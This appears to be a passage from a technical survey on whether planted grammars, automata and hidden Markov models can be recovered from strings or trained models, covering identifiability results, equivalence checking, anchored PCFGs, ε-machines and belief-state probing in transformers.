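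This guarantee covers only planted grammars that are already canonical. For the strings a, aa, aaa and so on, the same construction finds one prime class, X, and gives the rules S → X, X → X X and X → a. Apart from the extra start symbol, this is the grammar with S → S S, which allows every grouping. If an experimenter had planted the right-branching grammar instead, the strong learner would get the trees wrong on every run, even though it learned the correct set of strings.

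Clark gives a similar example from logic. After seeing eight short formulas, the algorithm finds a grammar for the whole language of propositional logic, with one tree for each formula, but the trees differ from those in textbooks. Since (¬A) and (A ∨ A) are both formulas, "¬" and "A ∨" can stand in the same place, and the grammar treats "A ∨" as a unit. Clark considers the result adequate for working out what a formula means, but it would fail in a testbed that planted the textbook grammar and scored by isomorphism.

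The class of languages with such canonical grammars is also small. Kuriyama points out in *Distributional Learning of Context-Free Languages under Fixed Finite-Semigroup Typing* that the language containing only a and aa is not substitutable. Both strings are in the language, but adding an a in front of each gives aa, which is in the language, and aaa, which is not. The same argument works for any maximum length above one, so if an experimenter plants the language of all strings of a's but caps their length, the resulting language is outside the class. Some substitutable languages have infinitely many primes, and for these the construction gives no finite grammar.

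Researchers have found ways to learn larger classes, but these recover the language and not the planted grammar. Kuriyama sorts substrings into a fixed, finite number of types and requires substitutability only within each type. Separating odd lengths from even ones is enough to include the language consisting of a and aa. However, the learner has to know the types beforehand and can need very long strings. Even with only two types, some languages have grammars that grow in proportion to n, but the learner needs to see a string of length 3 × 2ⁿ − 2, which is 3,070 for n = 10.

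Kanazawa and Yoshinaka (2017), in *The Strong, Weak, and Very Weak Finite Context and Kernel Properties*, study learners that may also ask whether any chosen string belongs to the language. An extractor could do something similar with a trained model by looking up the probability the model assigns to any string. But weakly equivalent grammars generate the same strings, so the answers can help identify the language but not choose between its grammars.

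### Generating strings without identifying the language

A language model only has to produce strings, not identify a grammar, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that this is much easier. In their version of Gold's game, the learner outputs a string after each example and succeeds if, from some point on, its outputs all belong to the target language and are not among the examples so far. In the game with integers, a learner can succeed by always adding one to the largest number it has seen. This number is correct whether the language is "from −5 up" or "all integers", so the learner doesn't have to find out which.

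Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem covers every countable list of infinite languages, including the list of all infinite context-free languages. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains why generating from the first language on the list that contains all the examples can fail. If that language contains the true one and other strings as well, no example will ever rule it out. Kleinberg and Mullainathan instead build a chain of languages that all fit the examples, each contained in the one before. After n examples, they generate from the last language in the chain that is among the first n on the list. As *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) describes the proof, the true language eventually joins the chain permanently. Every language after it in the chain is a subset of it, so new strings from those languages belong to the true language.

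However, these subsets may get smaller and smaller, so the learner may end up producing valid strings from only a narrow part of the language. A model's ability to produce new grammatical strings is therefore weak evidence that it has learned the whole language. Allen-Zhu and Li were right to compare their models' probabilities with the true ones as well as checking that the completions obeyed the rules. The theorem is about what some algorithm can do, though, and doesn't show that trained transformers narrow their output in this way.

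Later work studies how much of the language a generator can cover. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025) summarise the main results in another paper titled *Language Generation in the Limit*. In general, a generator can't converge on producing every unseen string of the language, even if the examples are drawn at random instead of chosen by an adversary. But Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei showed in 2025 that it can cover a subset with positive density, roughly a share of the language that doesn't shrink to zero. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (2026) drops the requirement that every output be valid after some point, and measures precision and recall instead. Even if a generator covered the whole language, its output wouldn't determine which grammar had produced that language.

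Arenas and colleagues also ask how many examples a generator needs. Kleinberg and Mullainathan had proved that for any finite collection of languages, some fixed number is enough for every target language and every order of examples. Suppose two candidate languages have finitely many strings in common. If the generator has seen exactly those strings, they don't identify the target, and no new string is certain to belong to it. The generator may therefore need more examples than there are strings in the overlap. Arenas and colleagues show how to turn any computer program into two context-free grammars whose languages share exactly 2ᵗ strings if the program halts after t steps. No algorithm can tell in general whether a program will halt, so no algorithm can compute a sufficient number of examples for every pair of context-free grammars. For regular languages the number is computable, but in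 the worst case it grows double-exponentially with the number of candidate languages.

Researchers are still checking some of these recent results. In *GenLimitLib*, Li and Zhang (2026) translated definitions and theorems from 30 papers, including Gold's, into Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can verify. They repaired a gap in one published proof without changing its theorem. Of the 405 claims they catalogued, they fully formalised 217 and judged 14 to be inconsistent or contradicted as currently stated.

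## When string probabilities fix the grammar and when they do not

Weak equivalence does not depend on how often each string occurs. A model's training samples also carry information about frequency, so the relation that limits a testbed is stricter. Two PCFGs are *distributionally equivalent* if they give every string the same probability. *On the Computation of Distances for Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars* (de la Higuera, Scicluna and Nederhof, 2014) calls this language equivalence. Distributionally equivalent grammars are always weakly equivalent, because they give nonzero probability to the same strings, but weakly equivalent grammars can have very different distributions.

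The three grammars for strings of a's show how much frequencies add. Give the longer rule in each grammar probability 0.4 and the rule S → a probability 0.6:

| Grammar | a | aa | aaa | aaaa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S → a S, S → a | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.096 | 0.038 |
| S → S a, S → a | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.096 | 0.038 |
| S → S S, S → a | 0.6 | 0.144 | 0.069 | 0.041 |

The right-branching and left-branching grammars build a string of n a's by using the longer rule n − 1 times and S → a once, so the string's probability is 0.4ⁿ⁻¹ × 0.6. The grammar with S → S S uses S → a once for every a, so each tree for the string has probability 0.4ⁿ⁻¹ × 0.6ⁿ. The four strings in the table have 1, 1, 2 and 5 trees under this grammar.

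In a corpus of 10,000 strings, about 2,400 would be aa under either of the first two grammars and about 1,440 under the one with S → S S. Changing that grammar's probabilities wouldn't make it fit, because the frequency of the string a forces S → a to have probability 0.6, which makes the predicted frequency of aa too low. Frequencies therefore rule out S → S S, but they don't distinguish left-branching from right-branching.

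Frequencies can also show how many nonterminals a grammar has. In the right-branching grammar whose labels alternate between S and T, if S stops with probability 0.6 and T with probability 0.8, the strings a, aa and aaa have probabilities 0.6, 0.32 and 0.048. With a single nonterminal, every extra a would multiply the probability by the same factor, but here the factor is 0.53 for the second a and 0.15 for the third. If S and T stopped equally often, the string probabilities would be the same as for a grammar with one nonterminal. In either case, the mirror-image grammar would fit just as well.

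### Testing for identifiability with derivatives

A grammar can also mix the two directions. Let S → a S have probability x, S → S a probability y, and S → a the remaining 1 − x − y. The probability of a string of n a's is (x + y)ⁿ⁻¹(1 − x − y), which depends only on the sum x + y. If that sum is 0.4, every way of dividing it between the two recursive rules gives the same distribution, so the equivalence class has infinitely many members.

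Hsu and colleagues devised a test that detects this kind of ambiguity without anyone having to notice it first. The test uses a *Jacobian*, a table of derivatives with a row for each observed moment and a column for each parameter. For the mixed grammar at x = y = 0.2, the first three rows are:

| | Derivative with respect to x | Derivative with respect to y |
|---|---|---|
| P(a) | −1 | −1 |
| P(aa) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
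| P(aaa) | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The columns are identical, so raising x slightly and lowering y by the same amount changes none of the probabilities. The table has two columns, but its *rank*, the number of independent columns, is one. Longer strings add rows, but the two entries in each new row are also equal.

The general procedure is to choose parameters at random, compute the Jacobian there and compare its rank with the number of parameters. If the rank is lower, the parameters can change in some direction without affecting the data, so the model is not identifiable. If the rank is full, the model is locally identifiable. Earlier work had shown that the rank takes its highest value everywhere except on a set of measure zero, so one random point is enough.

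Counting parameters alone can give the wrong answer about whether a model is identifiable. For one restricted PCFG with two nonterminals, four words and two-word sentences, Hsu and colleagues' formulas give 16 constraints on 10 parameters, but the model is not identifiable because some of the constraints are redundant. For example, this model treats left and right children alike, so the probability of "b a" always equals that of "a b" and provides no new information.

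Hsu and colleagues ran the test with vocabularies of two to eight words, no more nonterminals than words, and sentences of two to nine words. General PCFGs failed the test for sentences of three, four and five words, even when it used the full distribution of sentences. Hsu and colleagues believe the failure extends to every length.

In a general PCFG, a parent node generates its two children as a pair. If it instead generates each child independently, the model is identifiable from the joint distribution of the words in three-word sentences, or from the distributions of word pairs in sentences of at least four words. Several dependency models, which link words directly and have no nonterminals, also passed the identifiability test with word pairs from three-word sentences. But independence severely restricts a grammar. If a verb phrase can consist of a verb and a noun phrase, or of an adverb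 and a verb phrase, then the grammar must also allow a verb and a verb phrase.

These results depend on a simplification. In an ordinary PCFG, the rule probabilities determine which tree shapes are common. Hsu and colleagues instead drew the tree shape uniformly from all binary shapes of the given length, independently of the nonterminals. All their models therefore share the same distribution over shapes, so the failure of general PCFGs comes from ambiguity in the labels and rules, not from confusion between left-branching and right-branching trees. The simplification also means the test doesn't directly settle the question for ordinary PCFGs, such as the ones in the table of a's.

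Passing the test does not rule out a second solution far from the first. Hsu and colleagues do rule one out for the version in which both children come independently from the same distribution, by constructing an estimator. A three-word sentence has two possible tree shapes, each with probability one half, so the statistics for each pair of words are averages of two unknown quantities. The three pairs give (X + Y)/2, (Y + Z)/2 and (X + Z)/2, which is enough to solve for the three unknowns X, Y and Z. Standard matrix methods then recover the parameters. Apart from exceptional parameter values, the only solutions are the k! renamings of the k nonterminals.

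Small vocabularies make identification harder, which matters because synthetic grammars often have few terminals. With more nonterminals than words, general PCFGs failed in every case Hsu and colleagues tried. The version with the estimator could still pass, but only with longer sentences. With a two-word vocabulary, even word-triple statistics required sentences of at least five words for three nonterminals and at least nine words for seven nonterminals.

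### Anchored grammars

Clark and Fijalkow take a different approach and look for conditions on the rules themselves. They assume that each rule produces either one terminal or two nonterminals and that the start symbol S never appears on the right-hand side of a rule. An invented grammar of this kind has seven rules:

- S → yes (0.2), S → N V (0.8)
- N → she (0.7), N → D K (0.3)
- D → the, K → kitten, V → sleeps

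It generates "yes" with probability 0.2, "she sleeps" with probability 0.56 and "the kitten sleeps" with probability 0.24.

A grammar is *anchored* if every nonterminal can be rewritten as a single terminal that appears in no other rule. Here "she" is an anchor for N and "the" is an anchor for D. This condition rules out a rival grammar that groups "kitten" with "sleeps". The rival replaces N → D K with the rules S → D X and X → K V, and adjusts the probabilities to give the same three strings equally often. X has no anchor because it never produces a single word.

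Clark (2021), in *Strong learning of some Probabilistic Multiple Context-Free Grammars*, gives an even simpler example. If the only string is abc, one grammar can group a with b and another can group b with c, and each needs an unanchored nonterminal for the group. Clark also considers a larger class of grammars, in which one nonterminal can produce separate pieces of a string. These grammars allow a third structure, which groups a with c and inserts b between them.

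A grammar is *locally unambiguous* if, for every rule, there is some string whose parses all use that rule at the same point, even if they differ elsewhere. This condition excludes grammars in which some rule's contribution can't be isolated because the same words can always be parsed without using the rule at that point.

A grammar is *strictly upward monotonic* if adding any new rule, without adding new symbols, would enlarge the set of strings it generates. The right-branching grammar for strings of a's fails this condition because adding S → S a would produce no new strings. The condition also prevents an anchored grammar from having two nonterminals that occur in exactly the same contexts, because adding a rule that lets one produce the other's anchor would generate no new strings.

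Anchoring and upward monotonicity are enough to determine the rules from the set of strings alone. Since only N produces "she", "she" occurs in exactly the contexts where N can occur. The rule N → D K is therefore in the grammar if and only if "the kitten" can appear everywhere that "she" can. Clark and Fijalkow use this to prove that two weakly equivalent grammars that satisfy both conditions are isomorphic. Frequencies and local unambiguity are needed only to determine the probabilities of the rules.

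Suppose that a, b and c are anchors for A, B and C, and let E(u) be the average number of times that u occurs in a string. Then the weight of the rule A → B C is

θ(A → B C) = E(bc) / (E(b) × E(c)) × e^(−ρ)

The fraction measures how much more often b and c occur next to each other than their separate frequencies would suggest. Its logarithm is the pointwise mutual information, which linguists have long used to find phrases. The number ρ measures how differently a and bc are distributed over contexts, where a context is everything before and after them in the string. Each context of a has a ratio, which is the share of a's occurrences found there divided by the share of bc's occurrences found there. ρ is the logarithm of the largest ratio, so it is zero when a and bc have the same distribution over contexts.

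The largest ratio matters because bc can also arise in other ways. In any context, other derivations can only add to the probability that bc gets from A → B C, so each context gives an upper limit on the rule's weight. Local unambiguity guarantees that in at least one context no other derivation contributes, so the lowest of these limits equals the weight.

In the example, "the", "kitten" and "the kitten" each occur 0.24 times per string, so the fraction is 0.24 / (0.24 × 0.24), or about 4.17. Both "she" and "the kitten" occur only before "sleeps", so ρ is zero and the weight is 4.17. To convert the weight to a probability, first multiply it by the average numbers of D's and K's per string, also 0.24 each, which gives 0.24 uses of N → D K per string. The grammar uses N → she 0.56 times per string, so the probability of N → D K is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.56) = 0.3, which matches the planted value.

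Clark and Fijalkow turn the formula into an estimator and prove that, given enough strings, it almost certainly returns a grammar isomorphic to the planted one, with weights arbitrarily close to the true ones. This is consistent with the failure of general PCFGs in Hsu and colleagues' test, where every possible rule has a nonzero probability, whereas an anchored grammar sets many of those probabilities to zero. Anchored grammars have measure zero among all PCFGs, so a theorem about almost all PCFGs need not apply to them.

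Most planted grammars also leave out many possible rules, so the result for anchored grammars is the more relevant of the two for testbeds. But its conditions are assumptions about the planted grammar, and an experimenter cannot confirm them from the strings. If the experimenter had planted the rival grammar, with "kitten sleeps" as a unit, the data would have had the same distribution and the estimator would still have converged on N → D K. The layered grammars of Allen-Zhu and Li also fall outside the theorem, because none of their rules produces a single symbol, so no nonterminal can have an anchor.

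An experimenter could make the planted grammar recoverable in principle by giving each nonterminal its own terminal and checking that the other two conditions hold. But the training data would then contain a visible label for every nonterminal, and an extractor that succeeds with these labels may do worse without them.

### Approximate anchors

Clark and Fijalkow also tested a practical variant of their algorithm on grammars that break the conditions. They generated PCFGs with 10 nonterminals, 1,000 terminals and every possible rule. They varied how evenly probability was spread over the rules, since a more even spread makes the strings more ambiguous. For each setting they made 100 grammars and sampled a million sentences from each. They gave the learner the number of nonterminals. It looked for anchors among words that occurred at least 1,000 times, using only the words immediately before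 and after them, and then refined its estimates with the inside-outside algorithm, a version of EM for PCFGs.

The evaluation used 1,000 new trees per grammar and compared the learner with a grammar estimated from the correct trees. When probability was spread most evenly, both the learner and this comparison grammar did little better than random trees. The learner did better when probabilities were more concentrated, and its accuracy fell smoothly as ambiguity increased. It failed mainly when nonterminals rarely produced a word directly, which left their anchors too rare to use.

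These grammars belong to a class that is not identifiable. Clark and Fijalkow's explanation for any success in recovering them is that every nonterminal has a word that comes almost entirely from it. Different parameter settings can still produce the same distribution, but they will all be close together. For a testbed, the number of equivalent grammars can therefore matter less than how much their trees differ.

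To see whether real language has anchors, Clark and Fijalkow examined a collection of speech to a young child, in which linguists had marked the phrases. For each type of phrase they found how often it was a single word, and which word came closest to being an anchor:

| Type of phrase | Share that are one word | Best anchor | Share of that word's uses that are this phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun phrase | 70% | he | 100% |
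| Adverb phrase | 84% | already | 100% |
| Verb phrase | 11% | crying | 82% |
| Prepositional phrase | 8% | for | 13% |
| Clause | 2% | none | – |
| Subordinate clause | 0.5% | if | 0.2% |

Noun phrases have good anchors because pronouns can replace them, but no single word can replace most clauses. Clark and Fijalkow conclude that the method could learn simple sentences but would need longer anchors for sentences with embedded clauses. They also regard simple PCFGs as very poor models of natural language, so even perfect anchors would not make the theorem apply to English. Clark later calls anchoring a reasonable assumption for context-free grammars with far more words than nonterminals. For the larger class of grammars with separated pieces, which needs pairs of anchors, Clark considers the assumption unreasonable if the terminals are words.

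### What brackets add

Anchors remove the ambiguity by restricting the grammar. The alternative is to use better data, such as bracketed strings, which distinguish the left-branching grammar from the right-branching one.

Brackets also make learning computationally easier. In *query learning*, a learner can ask whether a string belongs to the language and whether its current guess is correct, and it receives a counterexample if the guess is wrong. Nitay, Fisman and Ziv-Ukelson (2020), in *Learning of Structurally Unambiguous Probabilistic Grammars*, recall that learning context-free grammars from such questions with ordinary strings is as hard as breaking important cryptographic systems. In 1988, Yasubumi Sakakibara showed that a learner can do it in polynomial time if the questions and counterexamples use bracketed strings. Dana Angluin had already found an efficient way to learn finite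 automata from queries about strings. Sakakibara extended her method to trees, which works for context-free grammars because a finite automaton that reads trees can recognise the derivation trees of any such grammar.

Nitay and colleagues adapt this approach to PCFGs. When the learner asks about a bracketed string, it now receives the string's probability, and a counterexample is a bracketed string to which the learner's guess gives the wrong probability. The existing algorithm for trees with weights can return negative weights, which no PCFG has. But if the weights are required to be positive, the learner could need infinitely many reference trees for some PCFGs.

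Nitay and colleagues therefore restrict the class to *structurally unambiguous* grammars, in which each bracketed string has at most one way of labelling its tree. A string without brackets can still have several trees. Their algorithm finds the rules and weights of such a grammar in polynomial time, with no more guesses than the grammar has nonterminals.

Even when the strings are bracketed, a second nonterminal that stops as often as the first cannot be detected. A learner will normally return the smaller grammar, which is wrong if the experimenter generated the data with the larger one. Only labelled trees remove this ambiguity, and estimating a PCFG from them mostly means counting how often each rule occurs.

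An extractor can't get the probability of a bracketed string from an ordinary language model, because the model was trained on strings without brackets. A model trained on bracketed strings could provide it, but the experimenter would already have put the tree shapes into the training data, so recovering them would be no achievement. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* describes progress on learning PCFGs without trees as limited. One earlier result bounds the number of sentences needed, but only for a learner that can solve an optimisation problem that is NP-hard in general.

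### Checking whether two PCFGs agree

An extractor may return a PCFG that isn't isomorphic to the planted one. If the two grammars are distributionally equivalent, the extractor has done as well as is possible from strings alone. Otherwise, it has made an avoidable mistake.

No algorithm can always decide weak equivalence, but nobody knows whether one exists for distributional equivalence. Checking strings one by one can again reveal a difference but can't prove equivalence. Forejt, Jančar and colleagues, in *Language equivalence of probabilistic pushdown automata*, proved that a closely related problem is equivalent to the old problem of deciding whether two context-free grammars give every string the same number of trees. De la Higuera and colleagues point out that the result carries over to PCFGs, so an algorithm for distributional equivalence would provide one for the tree-count problem,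 and vice versa. Balaji, Clemente and colleagues (2023), in *Multiplicity Problems on Algebraic Series and Context-Free Grammars*, list the tree-count problem as still open.

If the strings contain only one letter, an algorithm can decide whether two grammars give every string the same probability. Balaji and colleagues turn each grammar into an equation for a power series, in which the coefficient of xⁿ counts the trees for the string of n letters. When the rule probabilities are included, the coefficient is the probability of that string. The right-branching grammar for strings of a's gives f = 0.6x + 0.4xf, and the left-branching one gives f = 0.6x + 0.4fx. These equations are the same because the order of multiplication doesn't matter, so the two grammars give the same probabilities to strings of every length. The grammar with S → S S gives f = 0.6x + 0.4f², which has a different solution.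 The method also covers languages whose letters always come in a fixed order, such as the one containing c, acb and aacbb.

A natural measure of how much two grammars differ is the *variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of strings. For the right-branching grammar and the one with S → S S, this difference is largest for the set {aa, aaa}. The set has probability 0.336 under the first grammar and 0.213 under the second, so the distance is about 0.123.

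De la Higuera and colleagues prove that no algorithm can compute this distance exactly for every pair of PCFGs. The distance reaches its maximum when the grammars have no strings in common, and no algorithm can always decide whether two grammars share a string. The paper proves similar results for several other measures, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is closely related to the loss used to train language models.

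An experimenter can still approximate the variation distance as closely as desired. All but a tiny share of the probability belongs to strings below some length, so the experimenter can add up the differences over those strings, or estimate the sum by sampling if there are too many. This can show that the distance between two grammars is less than 0.001, for instance, but not that it is zero.

Brackets also make comparison easier. In a fully bracketed string, a parser adds an item to its stack at each opening bracket and removes one at each closing bracket. *Weighted One-Deterministic-Counter Automata* (2023) cites a randomised polynomial-time algorithm that detects differences between probabilistic automata whose stacks follow the symbols in this way. Kiefer, Murawski and colleagues showed that this comparison is essentially as hard as checking whether a polynomial, written as a sequence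 of additions and multiplications, is always zero. Evaluating the polynomial at random points usually settles this quickly.

Comparing two grammars is also simple within Clark and Fijalkow's class, where grammars that assign the same probabilities to strings are isomorphic. A program can pair the nonterminals that share an anchor and check whether their rules have the same probabilities.

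## Automata and hidden Markov models: recovering the best predictor

Clark's canonical grammars exist only for a small class of languages, but every regular language has a canonical automaton. A *deterministic finite automaton* (DFA) reads a string one symbol at a time and moves between finitely many states. The current state and the next symbol determine the next state, and the DFA accepts the string if it ends in a state marked as accepting. The canonical automaton for a regular language is its DFA with the fewest states, which is unique up to renaming the states.

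### One state for each set of continuations

Suppose an experimenter plants a DFA for strings of a's of even length, with four states arranged in a circle and numbered 0 to 3. It starts in state 0, moves to the next state with each a, and accepts in states 0 and 2, so its state is the number of a's modulo 4. The prefix a leads to state 1 and the prefix aaa leads to state 3, but from either state the DFA accepts exactly when an odd number of a's follows. No string can therefore distinguish state 1 from state 3, and the same is true of states 0 and 2. Merging each pair leaves a DFA with two states, one for even lengths and one for odd.

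John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved the general version of this in the late 1950s. Two prefixes are equivalent if exactly the same continuations turn them into strings of the language. A DFA for the language must send inequivalent prefixes to different states, because what it accepts from a state doesn't depend on how it got there. It therefore needs at least one state for each class of equivalent prefixes. If it has exactly one per class, the language determines everything else about it. The symbol x must lead from the class of a prefix u to the class of ux, and the state for u's class is accepting if and only if u belongs to the language. Two minimal DFAs for the same language can therefore differ only in the names of their states.

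With the even-length strings as data, an extractor can at best return the two-state automaton. It cannot recover the planted four states, because a circle of six or eight states would accept the same strings. But the experimenter can always check whether an extracted DFA accepts the same strings as the planted one by minimising both and comparing the results, whereas no method can check this for every pair of context-free grammars.

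Frequencies can reveal the extra states, as they did for the grammar whose labels alternate between S and T. If the four-state automaton generates strings and stops with probability 0.5 in state 0 and 0.6 in state 2, the prefixes a and aaa lead to different predictions.

### Scoring a model against the minimal automaton

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues used this theory to test whether sequence models had learned the states behind their training data. A common test checks only whether the true automaton allows the model's most likely next symbol. The researchers showed how weak this test is with a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A move is illegal only if its column is full, so with 1,000 rows, a model that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal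 move in more than 99% of board states.

Vafa and colleagues propose two other metrics. *Sequence compression* tests whether the model allows the same continuations after two prefixes that lead to the same state. *Sequence distinction* uses two prefixes that lead to different states, and is based on the shortest continuations that are possible after the first but not the second. Recall is the share of these continuations that also separate the two prefixes in the model, and precision is the share of the model's separating continuations that are correct. A continuation counts as allowed if the model gives each of its symbols a probability above 0.01.

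Their main experiment used the street map of Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides, wrote routes between them as sequences of compass directions, and trained transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the next direction. A state here is the current intersection together with the destination. The results depended on how they had constructed the routes:

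| Training routes | Next turn legal | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with random traffic | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three models pass the usual test, and a linear readout of their activations correctly identifies the current intersection at least 91% of the time. Yet when two prefixes lead to the same state, even the best model treats them differently half of the time.

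The low scores in the first two rows may be partly due to the data. A perfect model of shortest paths would also score badly on distinction recall, because it would rule out many routes that the street map allows. The planted generator for shortest paths includes a rule for choosing routes as well as a map. Random walks are a fairer test because they can include any route.

The flaws affect how well a model handles detours. Vafa and colleagues forced detours by replacing some of the model's chosen turns with the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability. When they replaced 10% of turns, the share of valid routes from the shortest-path model fell from 99% to 6%. The random-walk model was almost unaffected at that rate, and still produced valid routes about half of the time when they replaced 75% of turns.

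They found a similar contrast in the board game Othello, where a model trained on synthetic games did well on both metrics and one trained on championship games did badly. GPT-4 solved all of their simple seating puzzles but had a compression precision of only 0.21.

Sequence distinction requires the reference automaton to be minimal. In the circle of four states, no continuation separates state 1 from state 3, so distinction recall would be undefined for that pair. Sequence compression does not require minimality, because two prefixes that lead to the same state have the same continuations in any DFA.

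### When hidden Markov models are identifiable

A hidden Markov model (HMM) also moves between states and emits symbols, but the symbols need not reveal which state it is in. Suppose an HMM picks one of two states by a fair coin toss at every step, and emits 1 with probability 0.9 in the first state and 0.1 in the second. Its output looks exactly like a series of fair coin tosses. The output would look the same if the two probabilities were 0.7 and 0.3, so no amount of data can determine them.

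Ted Petrie showed in 1969 that such cases are exceptional. If the number of states is fixed, almost all HMMs are identifiable up to renaming the states. *Identifiability of finite-state ε-machines from finite summaries* (Wieczyński, 2026) reviews later results with explicit conditions. One, by Gassiat, Cleynen and Robin, shows that the joint distribution of three consecutive symbols is enough to identify the HMM if the number of states is known, the transition matrix has full rank, and the emission distributions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The transition matrix in the coin-toss example does not have full rank, because the current state has no effect on the next one.

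Hisashi Ito, Shun-ichi Amari and Kingo Kobayashi dealt with the exceptions in 1992 by finding an exact algebraic test of whether two HMMs produce the same process. The test requires each state to always emit the same symbol, but any finite HMM can be put into this form by splitting its states according to the symbols they emit. An experimenter can therefore always check whether an extracted HMM produces the same process as the planted one. Wen-Guey Tzeng published a polynomial-time algorithm for this check in the same year.

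As with grammars, theorems about almost all HMMs don't guarantee anything about one that an experimenter wrote by hand. Whether an HMM is identifiable also depends on the class of HMMs it is compared with. One example is a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states, each with its own letter (A, B or C). At each step it stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. The state it arrives in then emits its own letter with probability 0.85 and each of the other two with probability 0.075. Mess3 meets all three conditions of the theorem by Gassiat and colleagues, so it is identifiable, up to renaming the states, among three-state HMMs whose symbols each depend on a single state.

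But many researchers use a wider class, in which a symbol can depend on both the state the HMM leaves and the state it enters. Write T⁽ˣ⁾ for the matrix of probabilities of emitting x while moving from one state to another, π for the starting distribution and **1** for a column of ones. The probability of a string x₁…xₙ is

P(x₁…xₙ) = π T⁽ˣ¹⁾ … T⁽ˣⁿ⁾ **1**

If S is an invertible matrix whose rows each sum to one, replacing every T⁽ˣ⁾ with S⁻¹T⁽ˣ⁾S and π with πS leaves the probability of every string unchanged. Each S cancels with the S⁻¹ next to it, and the last S has no effect on **1**. The result is a valid HMM as long as no entry becomes negative. All the entries for Mess3 are positive, so infinitely many choices of S meet this condition.

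In the planted version, the next letter matches the current state with probability 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.075 = 0.7725. If the process emits a letter first and then moves, this probability is 0.85, but the strings have the same distribution. For every value in between, another three-state HMM also fits.

### Causal states and the ε-machine

Applying the Myhill-Nerode idea to probabilities does give HMMs a canonical counterpart. Two pasts belong to the same *causal state* if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. The *ε-machine* has one state for each causal state and moves between them as symbols arrive. It is *unifilar*, meaning that the current state and the next symbol determine the next state, as in a DFA. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2025) describe it in *Taxonomy of Prediction* as the unique minimal model among optimal predictors. A model that only has to generate the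 symbols, without its state being trackable from them, can be much smaller.

Consider an HMM with two states, A and B. In A it always emits 1, and then stays or moves to B with equal probability. In B it either emits 1 and stays or emits 0 and returns to A, again with equal probability. Immediately after a 0, the state must be A. After n further 1s there are n + 1 equally likely histories: either the HMM never left A, or it moved to B at one of the n steps. The probability that it is now in B is therefore n/(n + 1), and the probability that the next symbol is 0 is half of that:

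| Number of 1s since the last 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the next symbol is 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.375 | 0.4 |

The prediction is different for every n, so the process has infinitely many causal states. The best predictor must count the 1s since the last 0, although the generator does not count. If someone found a counter inside a network trained on this process, it would correctly show how to predict the data, but it would be wrong to infer that a counter had generated them.

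The best predictor also depends on the direction of reading. Jurgens and Crutchfield point out that predicting the future and inferring the past generally require different models. A network that reads the data backwards could therefore have different states from one that reads it forwards, even if the same planted generator produced the data.

If the number of causal states is finite, the probabilities of strings up to some finite length determine the ε-machine. By a classical result, two HMMs with r and s states produce the same process if they give the same probabilities to all strings of up to r + s − 1 symbols. In September 2026, Wieczyński proved a different bound for *exact* ε-machines, in which some finite string reveals the current state with certainty. Suppose that for each state of the first machine, some string of at most a symbols reveals it, and that the same holds for the second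 machine with b symbols. Suppose also that any two states of the same machine give different probabilities to some string of at most d symbols. If the two machines give the same probabilities to all strings of length a + b + d + 1, they are identical up to renaming of states.

The proof uses a string that reveals the states of both machines at once. The string begins with one that brings the second machine into a known state, followed by one that reveals the state of the first. Because the second machine is unifilar, its state remains known while the rest of the string is read. The experimenter can then match the two machines' states by their predictions and use one more symbol to check whether their transitions match too.

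The new bound can be much shorter than the classical one. Suppose the probability of the next binary digit depends on the last m digits and is different for each of the 2ᵐ possibilities. For m = 10, the new bound is 22 symbols and the classical one is 2,047. Wieczyński also constructs pairs of such machines that agree on all strings of length m, so for m = 10, a testbed that trains only on ten-digit sequences could not distinguish them. The new bound is not always shorter, and because it assumes exact probabilities, it doesn't give the number of samples an experimenter needs. It also doesn't cover processes with infinitely many causal states, such as Mess3 and the two-state example above.

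### Belief states in transformers

An observer who knows the generator can summarise the past in a *belief state*, which gives the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. In the two-state example, the belief state after a 0 and three 1s is 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B. When the symbol x arrives, the observer updates the belief state η by multiplying it by T⁽ˣ⁾ and rescaling the result to sum to one.

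*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) looked for belief states in a small transformer trained on Mess3. The transformer had four layers and a context of ten symbols. Its *residual stream*, the list of numbers at each position that the layers update in turn, had 64 entries. Each belief state for Mess3 is a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one hidden state, and these points form a fractal.

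The researchers recorded the last-layer activations a and calculated the correct belief state for every possible input. They then used linear regression to find the weights W and constants c that brought Wa + c closest to the belief states. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, and the projected activations reproduced the fractal. A regression fitted to 20% of the inputs worked almost as well on the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression mapped everything to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not an artefact of the fitting.

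Their second process repeatedly emits two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if the first two differ. The generator has five hidden states, but an observer who doesn't know where each group of three begins passes through 36 belief states. Many of these give the same prediction for the next bit and differ only in what they imply about later ones. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between belief states (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) much better than distances between next-bit predictions (0.31). So the network represented information about later bits, although it was trained only to predict the next one. This information was spread over several layers, and the regression worked only on all of them together.

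A network can predict accurately without arranging belief states linearly. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that predicts the second process perfectly, even though the belief states are not linear in its activations. The linear arrangement in trained networks is an empirical finding.

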